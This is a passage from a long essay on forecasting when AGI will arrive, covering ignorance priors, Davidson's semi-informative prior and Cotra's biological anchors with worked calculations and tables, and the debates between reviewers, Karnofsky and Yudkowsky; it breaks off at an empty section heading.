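Norton thinks all these rules fail because no probability distribution can represent complete ignorance. Someone who knows nothing has no more reason to believe any one of these three statements than the others: AGI will arrive in the next ten years, it will arrive in the ten years after that, and it will arrive at some point in those twenty years. But the third statement's probability is the sum of the first two, so all three can be equal only if they are zero. Zero is also wrong, because someone who knows nothing has no reason to favour a statement's denial over the statement, and that would require a probability of 50%.

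Most philosophers blame the principle of indifference for such contradictions, but Norton blames the assumption that beliefs must be probabilities. In his account, a completely ignorant person believes every statement that logic doesn't settle to the same degree, and that degree is not a number. He also denies that the logarithmic prior expresses complete ignorance. The physicist E. T. Jaynes had argued for this prior by imagining two experimenters who use different units but are equally ignorant, and so must have the same distribution. Norton replies that if one measures in minutes and the other in seconds, both know that the first will get a number sixty times smaller, so their situations are not quite the same. Jaynes himself said that total ignorance is too vague a description to define a mathematical problem.

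Norton's state of ignorance has a serious drawback for forecasting. He acknowledges that it resists Bayesian updating, so forecasters can't use it to decide how far to revise their estimates when evidence comes in.

Imprecise probabilities are a less radical alternative. Instead of one probability function, a person has a set of them and reports a range, which would be 5% to 91% for someone unwilling to choose among the ignorance priors above. The person updates each function by Bayes' rule. If the prior range for some claim is 0.1% to 99.9%, evidence that is twenty times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false raises the bottom to 2%, while the top rises slightly. If the range includes every value between 0 and 100%, no such evidence will narrow it. To learn anything useful, people have to exclude the extremes at the start, which again requires knowledge. Norton rejects sets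 of probabilities too, partly because he thinks they only imitate ignorance indirectly.

Wilcox (2019), in *An Argument for the Principle of Indifference*, defends precise probabilities against very wide ranges. He argues that a person's confidence in any one outcome should fall as the number of possible outcomes grows. For example, we should be more confident of each year if an event will happen in one of two named years than if it will happen in one of fifty. A range of 0 to 100% is the same in both cases, and so is Norton's single degree of belief. The argument is persuasive when there is a natural way to count the outcomes, but with AGI the dispute is about whether to count years, tenfold bands or rates of progress.

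A Bayesian can hold that everyone should have a probability for AGI within ten years without holding that everyone ignorant of the matter should have the same one. *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017) presents it as common ground among Bayesians that a single precise function can represent a person's beliefs. But the post disputes an attempt to derive the Principle of Indifference from the rule that beliefs should match known objective chances.

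The best reason for having a single probability is that people must act. Suppose a government can spend $1 billion on preparations that will save $10 billion if AGI arrives within ten years and nothing otherwise. On average the spending pays if the chance is above 10%. An official whose range is 5% to 91% can't use it to decide, yet will either spend the money or not. Yudkowsky argues that people give more weight to some futures than to others when they plan, whether or not they admit to having probabilities. He adds that these probabilities are intuitive and that nobody should expect them to be very good. A defender of ranges could reply that a forced choice doesn't show what the official believed. The official would still have to pick a figure or some other rule for deciding.

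Brian Weatherson takes a position between the two camps. In *Should we respond to evil with indifference* (2005), he argues that uncertainty is our default state, and that being entitled to treat something as a risk with known odds is "a cognitive achievement". Norton likewise accepts assigning equal probabilities when people know enough to say which possibilities to treat as equal. For AGI, that knowledge might include how often ambitious research projects succeed and how long they take, which we can't learn by counting the years since 1956.

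## Reference classes and Davidson's semi-informative prior

Forecasters can learn how often ambitious projects succeed by looking at past ones. They call a set of similar past cases a reference class, and they call the share of those cases in which an event happened the base rate. Suppose a quarter of hard problems in computer science were solved within twenty years of serious work. Someone who knew only that AGI is such a problem could start from a 25% chance of success in the field's first twenty years.

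AGI belongs to many reference classes. It is a goal that a large scientific field is trying to reach, a technology that would transform work, and an old dream like immortality or turning lead into gold. These classes have very different base rates, and the historical record doesn't show which one to use. A narrower class has more similar cases but fewer of them, and the narrowest contains only AGI, with no successes to count.

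Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It is a familiar objection to defining probability as a frequency, but Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it also affects versions of the other main interpretations, including the one that treats probabilities as degrees of belief. Some versions seem to escape it, but he thinks they don't make clear why anyone should use probabilities as a guide to life. So a forecaster can't avoid the problem by calling the 25% a personal opinion.

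### Turning a base rate into a forecast

In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson tried to base a forecast on several reference classes. He wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. He defined AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

Davidson imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956 and each year heard only how much effort had gone into AI and that AGI had not yet arrived. He asked what that person should believe in 2021 about when AGI would arrive. He deliberately left out what AI systems could do, how they worked and what AI researchers expected.

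His model treats AI research as a series of trials, each with the same unknown chance of producing AGI. The forecaster chooses four inputs:

- The first-trial probability, *f*, is the chance of success on the first trial, as judged before research began.
- The number of virtual successes controls how quickly failures lower that chance.
- The start of the regime is the date from which failures count as evidence.
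- The definition of a trial can be a year, an amount of research or an amount of computing power.

"Virtual" successes are imaginary observations. With one virtual success and *f* = 1/300, the forecaster starts as if they had already watched 300 trials, of which 299 failed. Each year without AGI adds a real failure to the imaginary ones. After *n* real failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(*n* + 1/*f*). Multiplying together the chances of failure over the next *m* trials, and subtracting the result from one, gives:

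*chance of success in the next m trials = m ÷ (n + m + 1/f − 1)*

The term 1/*f* − 1 is the number of imaginary failures. Counting from 1956, there had been 64 failed years by the end of 2020, and 16 years remained until the end of 2036, Davidson's target date. Laplace's rule sets *f* = 1/2, which gives 16 ÷ (64 + 16 + 1), or about 20%. With *f* = 1/300, the chance is 16 ÷ (64 + 16 + 299), or 4.2%.

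Under Laplace's rule, 64 real failures far outnumber the single imaginary one. With *f* = 1/300, there are almost five imaginary failures for every real one, so the forecast still depends mostly on what the forecaster thought before research began.

The number of virtual successes matters less. Suppose *f* is 1/100 and fifty years pass without success. The chance of success in the next year falls to 1/600 with 0.1 virtual successes, 1/150 with 1, and 1/105 with 10. Davidson found the drop to 1/600 too large and the drop to 1/105 too small, and preferred to use between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes. Within that range, the chance of AGI by 2036 at *f* = 1/300 varies only from 3.6% to 4.2%.

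### What each class suggests

To get *f* from a reference class, a forecaster can run the formula backwards. If a class implies a chance *q* of success in the first *m* years, then 1/*f* = 1 + *m*(1 − *q*)/*q*. The invented figure of 25% within twenty years gives *f* = 1/61. Davidson used four classes:

| Reference class | Reasoning | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036, judged in 2020 |
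|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Cautious: 25% within 100 years. Optimistic: 50% within 50 years | 1/300 to 1/50 | 4% to 12% |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Of ten such technologies, expect fewer than 0.5 to arrive in a decade | Below 1/100 | Below 9% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | Only two such events in history | Below 1/130 | Below 8% |
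| Notable mathematical conjectures | An open conjecture has a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year | About 1/170 | 6% |

Davidson thought the first class was the most relevant. He listed eleven major achievements in science and technology, which took a median of 75 years. At face value, that gives *f* = 1/76 and a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. But a list of achievements leaves out the fields that never reached their goals. If there were two such fields for every success, only one field in six would have succeeded within 75 years. That would lower *f* to 1/376 and the chance of AGI by 2036 to 3.5%. Davidson tried to correct for this in his cautious estimate, but he had to guess the size of the correction.

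The class of technologies under development in 2020 is a check on the method. If the same reasoning gave ten technologies a good chance of arriving within a decade, it would predict several revolutions every decade. The class of technologies that transformed society quantifies the common objection that AGI would change too much to be realistic. Davidson assumed that two such transformations had occurred and made the chance of another in any year proportional to that year's technological progress. He warned that there may be no past event with an impact comparable to AGI's.

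The best data, from AI Impacts, is on mathematical conjectures, but Davidson considered them the least relevant reference class because proving a theorem may have little in common with building AGI. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern, who reviewed the report, thought Davidson had dismissed them too quickly, since they show how often breakthroughs happen. Base rates can also go out of date. The figure of 1 in 170 describes human mathematicians, and it is probably too low even for mathematics now that AI is proving famous conjectures.

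Davidson settled on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 for *f*, with a best guess of 1/300 or "perhaps higher". He called all four arguments fairly weak. He picked these classes because he could get numbers from them, and thought a reasonable person could differ from his figures by a factor of three or more. He later acknowledged that knowing AGI had not arrived might have influenced his range. If so, he had counted the same failures twice, and his range was too low.

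### Counting effort instead of years

The start date also affects the result, though less than one might expect. Davidson considered a start date of 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable to a very rich buyer. Moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 4.8% if *f* is 1/300, and from 9% to 12% if *f* is 1/100.

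If the count starts in 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate their work since then, the chance is about 0.2% for any *f* in Davidson's range. This treats a year in the Bronze Age as equal to a year now. When he weighted each year by its technological progress, the whole period before 1956 counted for only about 139 modern years, and the chance at *f* = 1/300 was 3.1%.

A similar adjustment is possible within the history of AI, because the field has grown. Davidson's second kind of trial is a 1% increase in the total AI research done so far. He used percentages because he did not know even the order of magnitude of the effort needed. To choose *f*, he assumed that his figures for calendar years described a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930. AI research seemed to be growing at about 11% a year, judging by the number of published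 papers. Each year of AI research therefore counts as about 2.5 ordinary years. The 64 years of failure become 160, the 16 years to come become 40, and the formula gives 40 ÷ (160 + 40 + 299), or 8%.

For computing power, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount used to develop an AI system. To convert computing power into an equivalent amount of research, Davidson used OpenAI's finding that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for an image-recognition test by a factor of 44 in seven years, while the total amount of research roughly doubled. A factor of 44 is about five and a half doublings, so he treated one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of computing power. At 4.3% growth, research takes 16.5 years to double, so each doubling of computing power counts for as much as about 3.3 years of research growth.

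By this measure, the roughly 59 doublings between 1956 and 2020 count as 193 years of failure. If spending on the largest training run reached only $100 million by 2036, there would be 11 more doublings, equivalent to 36 years, and the chance of AGI by then would be 7%. If it reached $100 billion, there would be 21 more, equivalent to 69 years, and the chance would be 12%. Davidson averaged these with the results of three other rules, which use the computing power of the brain or of evolution, to get a central figure of 15%.

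His results for AGI by 2036, judged in 2020, were:

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a late start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more research | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The figures rise down the table mainly because AI research and computing power grew so fast that each calendar year counts as more than one ordinary year, while the number of imaginary failures stays the same. The central figure for computing power is also higher because half its weight is on rules that start late and so include few past failures.

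### Mixing the rules

Davidson gave each of the three definitions an initial weight of 30% and put the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. He then updated the weights by Bayes' rule, which reduced the weight of any definition that had made AGI by 2020 likely.

A simpler mixture assigns 20% to AGI being impossible and 80% to the calendar-year rule with *f* = 1/300. The chance of no AGI by 2020 was 82% under that rule and 100% if AGI is impossible. Since AGI had not arrived by 2020, the weight on impossibility rises from 20% to 23%. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then 3.2%, compared with 4.2% under the calendar-year rule alone.

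Replacing *f* = 1/300 with Laplace's 1/2 lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 1%. Laplace's rule gave only a 1 in 65 chance of 64 straight failures, so those failures raise the weight on impossibility to 94%. A forecaster who starts out extremely optimistic can therefore end up more pessimistic than a moderate one, because the same failures are stronger evidence of impossibility for the optimist.

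Davidson's full mixture gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His low estimate for 2036 was 1%, based on *f* = 1/1000, no weight on computing power and a 20% weight on impossibility. His high estimate was 18%, based on *f* = 1/100, mostly late start dates, and faster growth in research and computing power. He considered both estimates quite extreme because each combines several one-sided choices.

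Davidson concluded that the failure to build AGI so far is a poor reason for thinking it very unlikely to arrive soon. A 1% estimate for AGI by 2036 must rest mostly on a belief, held from the beginning, that AGI would take many centuries, or on other evidence.

### The same formula at the end of 2026

Researchers have now failed to build AGI for 70 years, and ten years remain until the end of 2036. With *f* = 1/300, the chance of AGI by then is 10 ÷ (70 + 10 + 299), or 2.6%.

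| First-trial probability | Chance by 2036, judged at the end of 2020 | Judged at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 20% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |

Every figure has fallen by the same proportion. As each year passes, *m* falls by one and *n* rises by one, so the denominator stays the same and the chance falls in proportion to the years left. The extra failures have only lowered the estimate for a single year from 1 in 364 to 1 in 370, and the formula still gives a 4.2% chance of AGI within sixteen years. Davidson expected this kind of fall and calculated that if no AGI had appeared by 2025, his mixture's figure for 2036 would drop from 8.0% to 4.6%.

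Over the same six years, most people following AI moved their dates much earlier. The calendar-year formula would give 2.6% even if AI in 2026 were no better than in 1970, because it counts those years only as six more failures. The research-based version gives about 5% if the field kept growing at 11%. The version based on computing power can reflect more of what happened, since spending on the largest training runs has already passed the $100 million that Davidson's cautious forecast allowed for 2036. But none of the three versions uses information about what AI systems can do.

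That would be a serious flaw in a forecast, but Davidson offered his figures as a prior, to be combined with evidence about AI itself. A chance of 2.6% is odds of about 1 to 37, so the evidence would need to be 37 times likelier if AGI is coming by 2036 than if it isn't. That sounds like a lot, but with *f* = 1/300 most of the probability lies after 2100, and AI as good as today's might be very surprising if AGI were that far off. With invented figures for how likely such AI would be in each case, Bayes' rule gives:

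| When AGI arrives | Prior at the end of 2026 | Chance of AI as good as today's | Probability after allowing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2036 | 2.6% | 50% | 27% |
| 2037 to 2100 | 14% | 20% | 57% |
| After 2100 | 83% | 1% | 17% |

The chance of AGI by 2036 rises tenfold, so a low prior is compatible with fairly short timelines. But the result depends heavily on the 1%. Someone who agrees with Benson-Tilsen that today's successes reveal little about the missing ideas might use 20% instead, which would make the chance by 2036 only 6%. Choosing between the two figures requires a judgment about AI that the formula can't provide.

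The number should therefore fall under a prior of this kind, but it would be a mistake to quote 2.6% as a complete forecast. Davidson also acknowledged that a prior helps little when the evidence it excludes is strong. For example, a base rate for iPhone releases is unnecessary once Apple has announced the date of the next one. The evidence about AI is far less decisive than that, but it is much stronger than it was in 2020, so the prior matters less.

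### What the reviewers disputed

Open Philanthropy asked academics to review the report. The philosophers Alan Hájek, who had written on the reference class problem, and Jeremy Strasser objected that the draft's central figure of 7.3% was too precise. They thought the inputs were too vague and subjective to justify a decimal place, and they called for a wider range. They added that some philosophers would reject any single figure and require an imprecise probability.

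Halpern had a similar objection. A coin known to be fair and a coin of unknown bias both get a 50% probability of heads, although a person knows much more about the fair one. He wanted Davidson to keep a set of probability distributions, each with its own weight, instead of merging them. If the goal was a single number, he thought Davidson's was as reasonable as any other, but he would not have bet money on it. He also suspected that ten clever people would think of important factors Davidson had missed, such as a government hostile to AI or an attack on a country about to build AGI.

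Keeping the distributions separate can change what people should do. In his reply, Davidson gave an example in which investing in AI safety is worth 3 if AGI is near and 0 if it is far away, while not investing is worth 1 either way. Of five equally weighted distributions, one implies that AGI is near and four that it is far. Investing is then worth 3/5 on average, less than 1, so maximising expected value means not investing. Halpern preferred to minimise the worst regret, the loss from making the wrong choice. The worst regret is 1 from investing and 2 from not investing, so someone following his rule would invest. Davidson agreed that merging the distributions was a real choice. He had wanted to start with the simplest analysis, and comparing decision rules would have required estimates of what each action was worth.

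In his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020), the economist Robin Hanson worried most about the shape of the model's distribution. If the true distribution has a hump in the middle and the model's falls steadily from the start, the two will differ most at the earliest dates. He was therefore more comfortable using such a simple model to estimate a median than to estimate a small chance of early arrival, and Davidson used it for the second purpose. With *f* = 1/300, the model's median is more than 360 years after 2020, while Davidson's headline figure covers only the first sixteen of those years.

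Davidson's main defence was to try other shapes. He modelled AGI as several independent tasks that all have to be completed, which makes success very unlikely in the early years. With the chance of success in the first hundred years kept at about 25%, the chance of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two tasks and 6.9% with a hundred. When he assumed that researchers had to complete the tasks in sequence, the yearly chances changed by less than a factor of two after about fifty years.

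However, these models make no assumption about how many tasks remain, and there may be only one. If three independent tasks had each remained unfinished after 64 years of effort, even Laplace's generous rule would give only a 20% chance of completing each one by 2036, and a 0.8% chance of completing all three. So the forecast is fairly robust to the shape of the curve but not to knowledge of how much work is left, which Davidson deliberately excluded. Halpern also thought Davidson paid too little attention to how the inputs should change after each breakthrough.

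The most important objection is that the first-trial probability, *f*, largely determines the answer. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) likewise treats the choice of reference classes as one of the most important parts of the framework. A LessWrong commenter on that piece called the prior "useless" because AI research had no clear-cut first trial. That goes too far, because nobody has to identify a first trial. Setting *f* = 1/300 is equivalent to giving even odds of success within the first 299 years. But the choice of 299 years over 99 or 999 rests on judgment, and Davidson called *f* both the most important input and a highly uncertain one.

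### Karnofsky and the burden of proof

Holden Karnofsky, who was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, used Davidson's figures in *Forecasting transformative AI* to ask how strong the case for a date must be before people should take it seriously. He put the chance of AI that could automate all the human work needed to speed up science and technology at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100.

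Many people respond that such a claim is too wild to accept without extremely good arguments. Karnofsky thought this was a reasonable first reaction, and had shared it. He thought it relied on some simple way of looking at the matter that makes the claim very unlikely. For example, someone who says their startup will be the next Google has to explain why it differs from the vast number of startups that failed to become that. Each such comparison sets a prior, and the lower the prior, the more evidence the claim needs.

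One of his comparisons starts from the number of centuries in human history. If our future is about as long as our past, the chance that any particular century is the most important is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000. Karnofsky argued for the top of that range, partly because civilisation is young and technology is advancing unusually fast, but his own estimate for this century was still about a hundred times higher.

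Another comparison uses economic growth, but the expectation it supports depends on the period chosen. The world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, which makes a sudden explosion in growth look implausible. Over thousands of years, though, growth has mostly accelerated, and extrapolating that longer trend gives growth of more than 30% a year starting between 2043 and 2065. Karnofsky accepted that steady recent growth was a reason to be sceptical of dates as early as 2036.

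He also considered the complaint that AI experts have always promised too much. According to the history he relied on, excessive optimism about human-level AI was mostly confined to 1956–1973. The excitement of the early 1980s was largely about commercial programs for narrow tasks. There have therefore been fewer false alarms about AGI than people often suppose, so this reference class gives less reason for doubt.

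Davidson's report gave probabilities of 8% by 2036, 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100. Karnofsky called these lower than his own figures "but not much lower". That is true for 2036, but his figure for 2060 is 50% and his figure for 2100 is two-thirds. To get from 13% to 50%, he needs evidence that is about seven times as likely if the AI arrives by 2060 as if it doesn't. For 2100, he needs a factor of eight. Good evidence can be that strong, so his burden of proof is moderate.

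But this conclusion also depends on *f*. With calendar years and Davidson's lowest defensible value, 1/3000, the chance of AGI by 2100 is 2.5%, and raising it to two-thirds requires multiplying the odds by about 77. A critic of Karnofsky's argument claimed that anyone who accepted the academic reviews would not base decisions on the report as Karnofsky did. Davidson replied that the reviewers had objected to the precision of the figures and the use of a single probability, but had not called the estimate too high or too low. His reply is fair, but Karnofsky's argument needs a reasonably large prior, and the reviewers did not endorse one.

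### A method or a convenient choice

Davidson described his approach as an "outside view", a term he took from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. An outside view starts from the record of similar projects rather than the details of the project itself, which is where an inside view starts. In Kahneman's best-known example, a team writing a school curriculum took an inside view and expected to finish in about two years. A colleague then recalled that around 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the others had taken at least seven years. The team ended up taking eight years.

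AGI has no obvious class of similar cases like the one Kahneman's colleague had. Davidson admitted to stretching the term "outside view" a little, since he also used trends in research funding and effort, and intuitions about which probability curves were unreasonable. In 2021 Kokotajlo argued that people had stretched it much further, to cover trend extrapolation, deference to experts and distrust of strange conclusions. He proposed that they stop using the term and name the method they meant. Otherwise, people may trust a weak analogy because of the good reputation that Kahneman's method earned on projects with close precedents.

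Critics also complain of "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's class with one of its own. Someone who expects AGI soon may compare it to the goals of successful sciences. A sceptic may instead compare it to extremely hard ancient ambitions such as teleportation, immortality and making cheap gold from lead, a class that one of Davidson's reviewers suggested. People turn to reference classes because they don't trust their own reasoning about the details, but they have to use the same reasoning to decide which class fits.

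Davidson's answer to the comparison with alchemy shows how much the method depends on reasoning about specific cases. He would give the philosopher's stone a lower first-trial probability, an earlier start and a larger chance of being impossible, because no serious science is looking for it. Humans show that general intelligence can exist. These are good reasons to treat AGI differently, but they are facts about AGI and alchemy and don't come from a base rate. The choice of reference class is therefore open to argument, though it isn't arbitrary.

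*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* calls for independent stress-testing of influential AGI forecasting models, such as those based on computing power. A prior like Davidson's could be one check on them. The check works best if forecasters choose their reference classes before they know the detailed model's result, and report the classes whose results differ from it. Davidson published the results for all four of his classes, so it is hard to accuse him of picking a convenient one. He also proposed testing the whole method by listing the technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter most in the twentieth century, giving each a probability in the same way, and seeing how many arrived.

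## Bounds from estimates of the computing power required

Davidson's prior leaves out almost everything known about how AI systems work. A more direct approach starts from the computing power used to train them, because people can measure it and project its growth. A forecaster estimates the least and the most computation that training AGI could take, projects how much developers will be able to afford each year, and finds the first year they can afford each amount. The first date is a lower bound only if training AGI requires at least the low estimate, and the second is an upper bound only if the high estimate is sure to be enough.

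The two figures can be very far apart and still give a usable range of dates, because computing power grows exponentially. If it grows tenfold every two years, a millionfold difference between the figures corresponds to twelve years.

### From one childhood to all of evolution

The best-known estimate of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. Cotra wanted to predict when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The human brain is the only proof that general intelligence is possible, so she looked for ways to estimate how much computation went into producing it. She measured computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP.

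Scott Alexander explains the arithmetic in his 2022 essay *Biological Anchors*. A brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, each passes on a signal about once a second, and each signal is equivalent to roughly one FLOP, so a brain performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. Growing up takes about 10⁹ seconds, so a human lifetime of learning takes 10²⁴ FLOP. For evolution, Cotra multiplied the 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons by 10²⁰ animals alive at any time and 10⁵ FLOP per second for each animal, roughly the figure for a nematode worm, to get 10⁴¹ FLOP.

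Cotra raised the lifetime figure to 10²⁸. Epoch AI's summary of the report gives two reasons why lower figures looked implausible: human designs are usually less efficient than nature's, and if those figures were right, AI systems that already existed would have had a good chance of being transformative.

Her other anchors lie between these two. Three of them are estimates of the computing power needed to train a neural network as large as the brain with the methods of 2020. The amount depends on the "horizon", which is how long the system must wait to learn whether it did well. That wait is a second for someone playing a slot machine and may be ten years for someone starting a company. A fourth anchor assumes a network with only as many adjustable numbers, or parameters, as the human genome has bytes.

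| Anchor | What training involves | Median FLOP | Weight | Affordable in about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2027 |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% | 2037 |
| Genome | Genome-sized network, feedback after years | 10³³ | 10% | 2040 |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2044 |
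| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% | 2054 |
| Evolution | The computation of all animals with neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2070 or later |

The medians are from Epoch AI's summary and the weights are from Alexander's. Epoch AI reverses the short and long weights, giving 15% for short and 20% for long. Cotra reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that all six figures were much too low.

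The dates in the last column follow from a simplified version of Cotra's growth rates. In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, and she expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025 and the cost to double every two years after that, up to 1% of the richest country's GDP. She also expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed every two to three years.

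A billion dollars in 2025 buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which five years of better algorithms make worth 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 2020 terms. The medium-horizon anchor is about 19 million times larger. The three trends together multiply developers' effective computing power by about 2.5 a year, so closing the gap takes about nineteen years. The date for the evolution anchor is later than the same calculation would give, because Cotra also limited how far prices and algorithms could improve.

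Cotra put a wide distribution around each anchor. Combining them gave a median of 2052 for transformative AI, with a 10% chance that it would arrive by 2031 and a chance of just under 80% that it would arrive by the end of the century.

Alexander noticed that four of the six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050, although the raw figures differ by seventeen orders of magnitude (factors of ten). He also tested the model by shifting the weights, cutting maximum spending to 0.1% of GDP, slowing economic growth and the fall in chip prices, and speeding up algorithmic progress. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. Because he made several changes at once, and they pulled in opposite directions, the test couldn't show how much each input mattered.

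### Whether evolution sets an upper bound

Engineers can plan, so they ought to need no more computation than blind natural selection used to produce human intelligence. But the estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP for that process counts only the activity of nervous systems. Rerunning evolution on a computer would also require simulating a world for the animals to live in, and nobody knows how detailed it would need to be.

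Evolution may also have been lucky. However rarely evolution produces intelligence, humans would find themselves on a planet where it had. If only one in a thousand planets with a history like Earth's produced intelligence, a project that copied the process would need, on average, about a thousand times as much computation, or 10⁴⁴ FLOP. Cotra's remaining 10% probability shows that she did not treat evolution as a hard bound.

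In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy gave conditions under which a biological figure would be an upper bound. If researchers quickly find the best algorithm for whatever computing power they have, and evolution had no access to better ones, researchers will match biology once they have as much computing power, or earlier if biology used its computation inefficiently. But this argument applies only to the anchors that count the computation biology did. Cotra puts most of her weight on the three anchors based on brain-sized networks, which depend on how well the methods of 2020 would work at a scale nobody had tried.

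An upper bound on the computation required gives an upper bound on the date only if developers can eventually afford that much computation. The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's whole model amounted to little more than the assumption that Moore's Law, the long fall in the price of computing, would continue. Alexander replied that this was one background assumption among many, like the assumption that no meteor hits Earth, and that working out the date was still useful. He is right that it is useful, but chip prices are much more likely to stop falling than a meteor is to hit Earth, so that possibility weakens the bound much more.

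The low estimate is not a firm lower bound either. Yudkowsky argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that engineers who understood minds well could build one with less computation than a brain uses. Neurons rarely fire more than 200 times a second, so a brain needs a great many slow parts to do what a chip can do in fast successive steps. If he is right, nothing about the brain rules out AGI that uses little computing power. Reaching the low estimate is also not enough by itself to produce AGI. Google's PaLM, a language model from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, more than the unadjusted estimate for a human lifetime, and it was not AGI.

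### Yudkowsky's case against the method

Yudkowsky mainly objects that computing power alone does not determine the date. He says the date also depends on how fast knowledge of AI grows and how much computing power AGI takes at each level of knowledge. Only the amount of available computing power makes a smooth graph, and ignorance of either of the other two factors is enough to make the forecast unreliable. He illustrates this with a joke law, under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months. Even if the law were true, nobody could use it to date the end of the world without knowing the current minimum.

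Alexander makes the same point with a Victorian who wants to predict space travel. The Moon travels through space, so the Victorian supposes that a ship the size of the Moon could too. The longest ship of 1858 was about 200 metres long, and ship length was doubling roughly every eighteen years. At that rate, ships would reach the Moon's size in 2052, which is also Cotra's median. Alexander admits to fudging the numbers. The Victorian has a good trend and a definite target, but no reason to think that size gets a ship into space.

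Yudkowsky thinks the comparison with the brain is just as arbitrary. A brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody expects AGI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because people know that brains and chips use energy differently. He sees no reason to think they use computation in the same way.

Yudkowsky's historical example is Hans Moravec, a roboticist who estimated in 1988 that a brain performs 10¹³ operations a second and that supercomputers would match it by about 2010. They did so in 2008, and no AGI followed. But Moravec may not have made the prediction that Yudkowsky attributes to him. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Kokotajlo checked the text and found that it gives 2010 as the date for a $10 million supercomputer with the power of a brain, and 2030 for a $1,000 personal computer. Kokotajlo read Moravec as expecting machines to surpass people in every important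 way within fifty years, by 2038, in which case the forecast has not failed.

A second objection is that a new method could make the calculation irrelevant. Cotra allowed for better algorithms, but Yudkowsky thought she had treated them as a way of doing the same thing with less computation. He argued that if better algorithms only halve the computation needed every two or three years, someone using the methods of 2006 should be able to play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, which he thought absurd.

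Christiano answered with figures from chess. With modern algorithms, an entrant could have won the 1995 computer championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computing power. With modern hardware, the same win would have cost far less than a thousandth as much, so by that measure hardware had mattered more. He added that the comparison reverses for the standard of play reached in 2015, because the old algorithms can hardly reach it with any amount of computing power. Algorithmic progress therefore looks far larger when measured against a new target than against an old one, which turned out to matter a great deal for Cotra's forecast.

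Carl Shulman, another researcher, defended computing power as the best single input. He argued that it had grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of researchers had grown by only a few, and that more computing power lets researchers run the experiments that lead to new methods.

Yudkowsky also invoked Platt's Law, a half-serious rule that every forecast puts strong AI 30 years ahead. Vernor Vinge's 1993 forecast was for 2023, and Cotra's 2020 median was 32 years away. Yudkowsky suspected that Cotra's model had enough adjustable inputs to produce whatever date felt reasonable. The evidence for the law is mixed. Matthew Barnett fitted a trend to past forecasts, and it implied that a forecast made in 2020 would put strong AI more than 30 years away. When he excluded dates after 2100, the median wait was 25 years.

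### Karnofsky's reply

Holden Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that the report was a way to limit the date, not pinpoint it. Cotra had written that by the time one expensive route to transformative AI is affordable, somebody will plausibly have taken that route "or any cheaper route". Yudkowsky accused her of ignoring the possibility of a new method, but a new method would be one of the cheaper routes, so that possibility was a reason to read her dates as a soft upper bound.

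Yudkowsky had anticipated this and replied that even the expensive route might not work. He suspected that GPT-3's exact design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Karnofsky thought that something close to that design, with decades of refinement, would probably be enough. Language models have since improved well beyond GPT-3's level, which favours Karnofsky's view, but this isn't a clean test because developers also added new kinds of training.

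In response to Platt's Law, Karnofsky pointed out that his own median was forty years away, and that people he knew had drawn medians of fifteen years or less from the same report. Cotra's model therefore doesn't always produce thirty years. But the spread also supports Yudkowsky's complaint about adjustable inputs, because the result of a model that can yield both fifteen years and forty depends mostly on the inputs its user chooses. Karnofsky's better reply was that if AGI does arrive between 2025 and 2040, people who said "a few decades" in the 1990s and 2000s were roughly right, so it is no embarrassment to have made a similar forecast.

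Cotra, however, offered her figures as a rough central estimate rather than a bound. She thought the model gave too high a chance in the first few years, when data, testing or regulation might hold AI back, and too low a chance by 2075, when someone would probably have found another path. If the report is read as a soft upper bound, its median of 2052 is compatible with AGI in 2028 but does not help predict it.

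### What happened to the growth rates

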